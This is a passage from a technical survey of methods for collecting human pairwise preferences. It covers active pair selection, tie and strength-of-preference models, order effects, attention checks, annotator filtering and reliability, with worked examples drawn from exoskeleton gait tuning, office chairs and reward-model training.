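There are two reasons for caution. Some of the information in a cross-prompt answer is about which prompts get better responses, which doesn't help a developer choose between responses to one prompt. The reward models improved at that task anyway, so this drawback can't have outweighed the benefit in these experiments. The more serious problem is that the judge was again a reward model, which puts every response on one scale, but a person may have no clear idea whether a good recipe is better than a good apology letter.

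In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) try to allow for this kind of difficulty with an ideal-point model in which the noise in judging an option grows with its squared distance from the ideal. Suppose one chair is 1 unit from the sitter's ideal and another is 2 units away. With Gaussian noise and a noise constant of 0.5, the sitter picks the closer chair 93% of the time. If the chairs are 10 and 11 units away, the figure drops to 61%, although the difference in distance is still 1 unit.

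Nadagouda and colleagues' method places the two options on either side of the current estimate of the ideal, a moderate distance apart, along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. It worked better than choosing pairs at random for tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot. But they assumed, without testing it, that people answer unreliably when the options are very different. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reliability depends only on the difference in utility between the options, so the two models can lead to different choices of pairs.

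### Where active selection fails

Active selection uses early answers to choose later questions, so it can go wrong if those answers are misleading. Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by simulating people who answered up to 50 comparisons between options with 3 to 15 features. They compared random selection with two active methods, one based on close pairs and the other on information gain, and tested the fitted models on 1,000 held-out comparisons.

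When the noise affected only the answers, information gain beat random selection even at high noise levels. Close-pair selection lost most of its advantage as the noise grew, probably because noise reverses more answers on close pairs.

Noise in the preferences themselves was more damaging. When each simulated person's weights varied from one question to the next, the two active methods did no better than random selection in almost every condition. Constructed preferences might vary in this way.

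The researchers also simulated people who changed their minds partway through. With five features, information gain usually recovered and overtook random selection. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random selection for the rest of the experiment, and sometimes worse. They had already used many trials to refine estimates of preferences the person no longer held. Early exoskeleton trials might have a similar problem if wearers' tastes change as they gain experience.

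The active methods' advantage also shrank or disappeared when a simulated person used features that the model lacked or decided by a series of if–then rules. A model with the wrong form can assign high probability to wrong conclusions, so its estimate of which question is most informative may also be wrong.

All these simulations used linear models. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested selection by information gain with neural networks. Their new method tracks uncertainty along 200 directions in the space of the network's weights, which takes much less computation than tracking it for every weight. On 12 simulated robot tasks, they compared it with four established ways of estimating uncertainty. Each model started with 8 answers about pairs of short movement clips, then received another 60 from a simulated judge that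 made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of pairs.

The table shows how much active selection improved each method over random selection. The score summarises, on a logarithmic scale, the probability the model gave to held-out answers over the whole run.

| How the model estimates uncertainty | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
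| Randomly switching off parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Normal approximation around the fitted weights | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the weights of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the established methods, but its benefit for the new method was small and not statistically significant. The choice of model could matter more than the choice of questions. With active selection, the new method scored 0.05 higher than the five networks. It gained only 0.01 from active selection, so with random questions it would still have scored about 0.04 higher than they did.

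The selection rule also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik chose close pairs, or pairs on which the sampled networks disagreed, active selection no longer helped the two best methods. Although the reward models differed in how well they predicted held-out choices, robots trained on them performed about equally well, so better predictions don't always lead to better behaviour.

Zhou and Biyik also used real answers from crowd workers. All the methods predicted these answers poorly, and active selection didn't beat random selection for any method. They suggest that the workers had different preferences, which models designed for one person can't represent. That is plausible, but inconsistent answers from each worker could have produced the same result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

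Active selection is therefore most likely to help when the comparisons come from one person with stable preferences and the model has roughly the right form. Researchers often can't check these conditions before collecting some data, so starting with random pairs is a sensible precaution. Mixing in more random pairs later limits the damage if the model is wrong.

### Actively chosen pairs make a biased test set

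If researchers with few answers test a model on some of the pairs that active selection chose, the measured accuracy will not apply to random pairs. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy pairs and 55% of close ones, and random pairs are evenly split between the two. Its accuracy on random pairs is 72.5%. If active selection picks close pairs nine times out of ten, the model's accuracy on the chosen pairs is 58.5%.

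The figures from Yang and colleagues show this effect in practice. The same starting model agreed with the judge on 54% to 55% of pairs in the sets selected for small predicted gaps, and on 61% to 63% in the sets selected for large ones.

Actively chosen pairs can also distort comparisons between models. They are hard for the model used to select them but may be easier for another, which could then score higher without being better overall. If people repeat only these pairs, their test–retest agreement will probably be lower than on random pairs, and the accuracy ceiling calculated from it won't apply to the whole space. Pairs from a search for the best option are also unrepresentative, since most lie near the current favourite.

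The simplest solution is to set aside a random sample of pairs for testing before active selection begins. After measuring the model's accuracy on these pairs, researchers can add the answers to the training data and refit the model, so the trials aren't wasted. Alternatively, they can weight each chosen pair by the inverse of its probability of selection. A pair that was four times as likely to enter the sample then counts a quarter as much. Weighting fails if the method always takes the highest-scoring pair, because most other pairs then have no chance of selection.

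Training on actively chosen pairs is less of a problem. If the model has the right form, maximum likelihood needs no correction, because each choice of pair depended only on earlier answers already in the data. If the form is wrong, the best fit depends on the mix of pairs, which active selection changes.

### Repeating a pair or asking a new one

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority answer reduces noise. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the answers are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

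0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

This is a gain of 8.4 percentage points for three times the cost.

For fitting a model, comparing three new pairs is usually a better use of three trials than repeating one pair three times and taking the majority answer. By the earlier rule, an answer with a reversal rate of q is worth (1 − 2q)² error-free answers, so an answer that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.16. Three such answers on different pairs are worth 0.48. The majority of three answers on one pair is wrong 21.6% of the time, so it is worth (1 − 2 × 0.216)² = 0.32, a third less.

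Part of this loss comes from the vote, which treats a 2–1 result the same as a 3–0 result. Researchers can avoid that part by giving the model all three answers. In the linear logistic model, three answers to the same pair contribute information of 3p(1 − p)xxᵀ, the same total as three equally informative new pairs. But all of that information is about one combination of weights, while new pairs can also provide information about others.

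New pairs have a further advantage when the model leaves something out. Suppose researchers want to know the average effect of raising the seat by two centimetres, and this effect depends on the other settings, with a variance of τ² between randomly chosen pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each answer as a numerical measurement of the effect with a noise variance of σ². With B answers in total and k answers per pair, the variance of the estimated average is

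(σ² + kτ²) / B

The variance is smallest when each pair is asked about only once (k = 1). If σ² and τ² are both 1 and there are 60 answers, asking about 60 pairs once each gives a variance of 0.033, while asking about 20 pairs three times each gives 0.067. Repeating pairs does equally well only if the effect is the same for every pair.

The same reasoning applies to deciding which of two models better predicts people's choices. On pairs where the models disagree, 60 single answers, each right 70% of the time, distinguish them more reliably than 20 majority-of-three answers, each right 78.4% of the time.

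Repeating comparisons is one way to get better labels, and Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied a similar trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained language models on yes-or-no questions, using either correct labels at a notional cost of $1 each or error-prone labels from a small language model at $0.10 each. With a budget of about $65 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels. At about $257, the best mix was 90% cheap labels, and at $4,097 it was best to buy only correct ones. Correct labels became worth buying once additional cheap labels had stopped helping much.

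Repeating comparisons improves quality less for the money than these prices suggest. Paying ten times as much bought a correct label, whereas paying for three answers that are each 70% accurate and taking the majority raises accuracy only to 78.4%. Repeats also can't fix systematic errors, such as an annotator misunderstanding the question in the same way each time.

Mallen and Belrose also tried active selection, buying the correct labels for questions on which the partly trained model was least certain. With a $257 budget, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but with $1,025 it made no difference. The 2-point gain is within the variation between runs.

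Repeats are still needed to measure noise. In the seat-height example, a single answer per pair is enough to estimate only the sum σ² + τ², while differences between two answers to the same pair depend on σ² alone.

Researchers can measure noise by repeating only some of the comparisons. If ten exoskeleton wearers each repeated 3 of their 30 comparisons, there would be 30 repeated pairs. If the true agreement rate were 68%, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points with 30 repeated pairs and about 9 with 100, treating the pairs as independent. To estimate the agreement rate for the whole space, researchers should choose the repeated pairs at random. They should also space the two answers far enough apart that people don't simply remember the first.

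### How many answers does a close contest need?

Repeats are also useful when the question is simply which of two options wins. In that case there may be no features to share information across pairs, and the number of answers needed depends on how close the contest is. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies a standard formula to human comparisons of AI models. If people choose the better model with probability 0.5 + δ, the required number of judgments is about

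n = 2.63 / δ²

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The constant is (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4, where 1.96 is the normal-distribution value for the 5% significance level and 1.28 is the value for the 90% chance of detection. Detecting the difference takes about 66 judgments if a model wins 70% of comparisons, 731 if it wins 56%, and about 26,000 if it wins 51%.

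Close contests are common enough to matter. Lee examined pairs of chatbots with at least 200 definite judgments on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site. In 6 of 34 pairs, the better chatbot won no more than 60% of the time, and telling the two apart typically took about 506 judgments. In a dataset of code comparisons, 41% were this close. A study that finds no significant difference between two such models may have been too small.

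Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. A pilot that small gives only a rough idea of how many judgments the full study will need. If one model wins 56% of 50 judgments, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. The full study might need 66 judgments, or there might be no difference to find.

Choosing the prompts carefully often doesn't help either. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread across many kinds of prompt, no method of allocating judgments does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. A two-stage method, which screens the prompts and then concentrates on the most informative ones, helps only if a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference. The theorem is about detecting an overall winner, so it is consistent with the gains from active selection in fitting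 a utility function, where each answer also provides information about other pairs.

For one person choosing a chair, settling a near tie is rarely worth the trials. A 56% preference corresponds to a utility gap of only 0.24 when c is 1, so choosing the wrong chair would make little difference to the sitter. But a developer deciding which of two models to release to millions of people may have good reason to collect 731 judgments. When the aim is to learn a utility function, a near tie is worth asking about if the options differ in ways that matter for many other pairs. The model can then learn from the answer without establishing which option is better.

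## How do the question and the trial procedure change the answers?

Two researchers could give the office-chair sitter the same pairs and get different answers if only one of them offers a "no preference" button or always presents the higher seat first. Some differences in procedure add random errors, which average out over many answers, but others bias the answers in one direction, and collecting more data doesn't remove that bias.

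### Forced choices and ties

The table compares five answer formats. A format gives its maximum information only if all possible answers are equally likely and the person makes no mistakes.

| Format | Maximum information | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 bit | Indifferent people have to guess |
| A, B or no preference | 1.6 bits | Some people call ties much more readily than others |
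| One of four category labels | 2 bits | People have to remember earlier options to label consistently |
| Seven levels, from "much worse" to "much better" | 2.8 bits | "Slightly better" means different things to different people |
| A ranking of four options | 4.6 bits | People have to see or remember all four |

Forcing a choice makes indifference look like noise. Suppose a participant firmly prefers one option in 75% of pairs and has no preference in the other 25%. With a "no preference" button, they could give the same answer both times they see each pair. Without one, they guess on the tied pairs and match their earlier guess half the time, so their test–retest agreement drops to 87.5%.

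Researchers who offer the button need a model that allows ties. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people to compare chatbot replies that differed in where an advertisement appeared. They used Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(tie) = ν√(v_A v_B) / (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A v_B))

Here v is e raised to the power of an option's utility, and ν sets how readily people call a tie. With ν = 1, people call a tie 33% of the time when the utilities are equal, 31% when they differ by 1 and 18% when they differ by 3. Among the definite choices, the probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. So if Davidson's model is right, discarding ties doesn't bias the estimated utilities, but it loses evidence that two options are close. If the sitter calls a pair a tie every time, discarding ties leaves no data about that pair.

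The treatment of ties also changes the measured accuracy. Suppose a model always picks a winner, and the sitter has no preference on 25 of 100 held-out pairs. If the model is right on 60 of the other 75, its accuracy is 80% when ties are excluded and 60% when they count as errors.

- If the researchers discard the ties, its accuracy is 80%.
- If they force the sitter to choose, it matches about half of the guesses and scores about 72.5%.
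- If they count a tie as a third possible answer, it scores 60%.

Ai and colleagues counted ties as a third answer, and their best model matched 55.8% of held-out answers. Random guessing would match 33%, so this figure isn't comparable with the 65–75% that reward models often reach on two-way choices. The share of ties also varies between people, from 0% to 25.7% across the 15 experts in Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings. A model could score differently for two experts with the same taste because one of them calls more ties.

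### Strength of preference

If people are asked how much better one option is, their answers can separate close pairs from obvious ones. In the chatbot retest described earlier, people repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their model learns a set of thresholds t that divide the range of utility differences into seven intervals. If g is the logistic function,

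P(label at or below level k) = g(t_k − (f(A) − f(B)))

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A's utility is 1 higher than B's. People then call A significantly better 12% of the time, better 26%, slightly better 24%, about the same 20%, and worse to some degree 18%.

Earlier methods also used strength labels, but their developers chose the numbers by hand, for example by giving strong preferences three times the weight of slight ones. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the best version of their method with three of these older methods, using three language models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. On average across the 12 combinations, it scored about 2 points higher than two of the older methods and 4 points higher than the third, but it beat all three in only 7 combinations. The older method that came closest varied, so learning the thresholds may mainly save developers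 from guessing which older method to use.

All the methods used the strength labels, so these results don't show how much the labels themselves help. Afsharrad and colleagues also compare their method with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which ignores them, for one language model and one dataset. Their method made 282 errors on a benchmark and the ordinary model made 433. They also report that the average score gap on wrong predictions fell by 87%, from 3.8 to 0.5. This drop is hard to interpret because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Their method penalises large thresholds, which could shrink every score gap, including those on correct predictions.

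People may not need to interpret the labels in the same way. As the researchers shifted more of the labels by one level, the benchmark score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Predicting the exact label is much harder. On 448 held-out pairs, the model gave the right level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time.

### Ranking several options at once

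Ou, Mayer and colleagues compared six answer formats in a study they wrote up in 2022 (*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, 2026). Each of 360 people used one format to tune either the settings of a news-summarizing program or the colours of photographs, with 30 people per format and task. Everyone worked on three articles or photographs. The first four rounds showed nearly random settings. An optimizer then chose the options until the person was satisfied or reached 20 rounds.

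The formats were:

- rating one option on a slider
- choosing between two options, with ties allowed
- rating several options on sliders
- ranking several options without ties
- ranking several options with ties
- placing several options in boxes labelled from "terrible" to "excellent", with ties allowed

People could also answer "I don't know" in every format. When ranking summaries, those who couldn't call a tie chose "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could. Some of them were probably indifferent and chose it as the closest available answer. The difference was smaller for photographs and could have been due to chance.

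Ou and colleagues recommend the labelled boxes and say this format led to higher utility than all the others in both tasks, but their statistics support this only for photographs. For summaries, estimated utility was significantly higher with pairwise choices than with the boxes, and the boxes did no better than the two ranking formats. Even these differences are hard to interpret, because rankings and pairwise choices don't fix the scale of utility and they used different optimizers for different formats.

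People's own satisfaction with the final result is easier to compare. It didn't differ significantly between the boxes and pairwise choices in either task.

By the fitted times, a round with the boxes took about 65 seconds for summaries and 22 for photographs, while a pairwise choice took 40 and 7. Judging by how long they took, people sorted four options per round. A strict ranking of four options can carry 4.6 bits, so the boxes could still provide more information per minute than pairwise choices, up to 4.2 bits against 1.5 for summaries and 12.5 against 8.6 for photographs. This advantage depends on people seeing all the options together. Exoskeleton wearers had trouble remembering more than two gaits, so they would have to walk in each one again.

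### Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

The painting study is a good test of this common claim because the same experts gave both ratings and comparisons. Their rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons. Ratings produced less agreement because the experts used the scale differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

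The advantage of direct comparisons over ratings is smaller for individual judgments. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into comparisons of the same pairs and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Direct comparisons scored 0.373 and converted ratings 0.306. Part of the larger gap in the rankings may come from combining many comparisons, which averages out mistakes.

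The experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on ratings, mostly because they made many more comparisons. Each comparison took roughly 42 seconds and each rating 34. With equal numbers of judgments, and therefore similar amounts of time, comparisons still gave more agreement than ratings.

However, the experts always rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break. By then they had seen every painting and practised applying the criteria. The researchers chose this order so that the comparisons wouldn't influence the ratings, and they acknowledge that familiarity may have affected the results. If half the experts had started with comparisons, the study would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the format.

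When the researchers repeated some comparisons, individual experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. But a study of similarity ratings, described below, found that scores can be repeatable too. The evidence supports using comparisons to rank options, but not the claim that scores are inherently unreliable.

### Order effects

People may favour whichever option they see first, or whichever they tried last. Ai and colleagues allowed for this by adding a constant δ to the log-odds of choosing the option shown first:

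log-odds = f(first) − f(second) + δ

Suppose δ is 0.4 and sitters like two chairs equally. They will choose the one they try first 60% of the time. If every sitter tries the mesh chair first, 100 answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70% for the share who choose it. With 10,000 answers, the interval narrows to 59% to 61%, so the extra data makes the researchers more certain of a preference that sitters don't have.

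Counterbalancing fixes this by showing each option first in half of the trials, so the sitters choose the mesh chair 50% of the time overall. The bias still affects individual answers, so it looks like extra noise unless the model includes δ. Randomising the order has the same effect on average, but in a 30-trial experiment it can leave one option first much more often than the other.

When a comparison is repeated, the order of the two options should be reversed. Someone who always picks the first option will give the same answer each time if the order stays the same, but will contradict themselves if it is reversed. Ai and colleagues ran the reversed test on eight language models acting as judges and found that, on average, the models failed to give matching verdicts on 31% of pairs. Also repeating the comparisons in the original order would help separate order bias from randomness.

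Exoskeleton wearers can't try two gaits side by side, which makes order harder to control. In LineCoSpar, wearers always compared the new gait with the previous one. If people favour the most recent gait by δ, each comparison makes the later gait look better by δ, and after a chain of 29 comparisons the last gait could appear 29δ better than the first. The Gaussian process would limit this drift by giving similar gaits similar utilities, but the model would treat much of the bias as contradictory answers. Having the wearer occasionally return to an earlier gait would reveal the problem, though each return would require an extra trial.

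### Trial length, practice and fatigue

Shorter trials allow more comparisons. The hip exoskeleton protocol described earlier took 45 seconds per pair, so it allowed at most 80 pairs an hour. The ankle comfort study used two three-minute walks per pair, which allowed at most 10 pairs an hour.

Longer trials would have to make answers far more reliable to compensate for yielding fewer of them. Suppose a short trial gives the right answer 70% of the time and a long one 90%. By the earlier rule for random errors, a long trial provides four times as much information as a short one (equivalent to 0.64 error-free answers against 0.16). But eight short trials fit into the same time, so together they still provide twice as much information as the long one.

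The better argument for long trials is that they may measure a different preference. A wearer might dislike strong assistance for the first minute but like it after five, and repeating short trials wouldn't correct the misleading answer. However, wearers may stop noticing a change before a long trial ends, as some did in the comfort study. The two exoskeleton studies also used different devices and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of trial length. A direct test would have the same people compare the same pairs at two trial lengths.

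Preferences can change with experience, as they did for first-time users of an ankle exoskeleton. Practice trials before data collection reduce this problem, but they take time and energy that tired wearers may not have.

Fatigue distorts the results most when it coincides with particular settings. If every wearer tries low torque first and high torque last, their answers about high torque also reflect tired legs. Randomising the order spreads the fatigue across settings. To measure how much preferences drift, researchers can repeat some pairs within a few minutes and others at opposite ends of the session. More disagreement between the widely spaced repeats would suggest that preferences changed, although answers given minutes apart may also agree more because people remember them.

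### Attention checks and known answers

An attention check tests whether someone is reading the question. Ai and colleagues asked their 12 annotators which reply placed the advertisement earlier, then had them submit its text. They replaced every record that failed with a new annotation. These checks don't depend on taste, so they shouldn't remove people for having unusual preferences.

Some surveys use a more obvious check, such as "Please select the first option." A careless annotator may notice it and still answer the other questions carelessly. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared such instructions with ordinary-looking preference questions that had an almost certain answer. They split 90 annotators into those who got every check right and those who missed at least one. The difference in the two groups' accuracy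 on the remaining questions was larger when the checks looked like ordinary questions.

A known-answer question works as a filter for careless annotators only if careful people nearly always agree on the answer. Suppose annotators must get 8 of 10 such questions right. Someone guessing at random passes 5% of the time. If careful annotators have a 95% chance of giving the expected answer to each question, 99% of them pass, but if that chance is 70%, only 38% pass and the filter would remove most of them.

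Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find questions with near-certain answers, then having human experts check them. In most of the six datasets they examined, a reward model matched over 90% of human answers on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. Screening people with these questions could select those whose preferences match the reward model's. Such people might also match the dataset's existing labels more often, which would make their work look better even if they had taken no more care.

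Paying annotators a bonus for passing creates another problem, because the researchers' theory predicts that they will put in just enough effort to pass, so the test result stays uncertain even with many questions. The researchers recommend a few tens of questions, up to a hundred. That is practical for a reward-model dataset, but not for an exoskeleton wearer who has 30 trials and whose correct answers are unknown.

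### Identical pairs and reversed repeats

Catch trials with two identical options don't require researchers to know anyone's taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two chatbot replies were, from 1 to 5. In the first round, people rated overall similarity. A day later, they rated similarity of meaning and of form (layout and writing style) separately. In each round, everyone saw two pairs of identical replies as catch trials. They also saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items after the original, with the two replies in reverse order.

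People gave identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 ratings and a 4 in the other two. When they rated a pair a second time, they gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 19 of 24 for meaning and 18 of 24 for form. No rating changed by more than one point.

These were judgments of similarity, so the numbers don't show how consistent people's preferences are, but preference studies can use the same method. In a study with a "no preference" button, identical pairs show how often people report a difference that isn't there. In a forced-choice study, identical pairs measure order bias directly, because the options differ only in position. Detecting a 60–40 bias reliably takes about 260 answers by the formula given earlier, so researchers would have to pool these catch trials across many people.

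### When filtering removes real disagreement

The similarity study also shows why disagreement with the group is a poor sign of carelessness. Annotators agreed with each other least about meaning (0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet on repeated questions they gave the same answer more often for meaning than for either of the other two types of rating. With only 24 repeats per type, these differences in consistency could be due to chance. Still, the annotators apparently had different but fairly stable ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

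Suppose 70% of people prefer mesh chairs, 30% prefer leather, and everyone chooses their favourite 90% of the time. A model that always predicts mesh correctly predicts 66% of answers. If researchers remove everyone who usually disagrees with the majority, the same model's accuracy rises to 90%, although it is still wrong about what 30% of the original group prefer.

Filtering by each person's own consistency would keep both groups. But it could still remove people whose preferences depend on context, or who happened to get more close pairs. Zhao and colleagues instead flagged the experts who differed most from the group, reviewed their work and kept all of them.

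Ou and colleagues kept data from 360 of their 635 participants. Their criteria included consistent personal details and a minimum time per round of three seconds for text and one second for images. These rules could change the mix of people even though they don't refer to anyone's preferences, for example by excluding those who decide quickly. Reporting a model's accuracy before and after filtering would show how much it depends on these rules.

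### Why reliable averages don't mean reliable answers

To check whether their results were stable, Ai and colleagues randomly split their 258 conversations into two halves. They estimated the popularity of the four advertisement positions in each half and measured the correlation ρ between the two sets of estimates. They used the Spearman–Brown formula, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), to estimate the reliability of the full dataset. For overall preference, the estimated reliability averaged about 0.97 over 100 splits.

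This is much higher than their best model's 55.8% accuracy, but the two figures measure different things. If people choose one position over another 60% of the time, two single answers will match only 52% of the time, while two averages of 400 answers will usually be within a few percentage points of each other.

The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of how unreliable the single answers could be. If one answer has reliability r, the average of k answers has reliability

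kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Each position appeared in 774 comparisons of overall preference per condition. With k = 774, a single-answer reliability of 0.04 is enough to produce 0.97. The formula assumes that the answers are interchangeable measurements, which is only approximately true here.

High split-half reliability also doesn't rule out systematic errors. The researchers split the data by conversation, so the same 12 annotators could contribute to both halves. Any taste or bias they shared would appear in both halves and raise the correlation. Splitting the annotators into two groups would test whether the result holds for other people, and asking each annotator to repeat some comparisons would test whether their answers are reliable.
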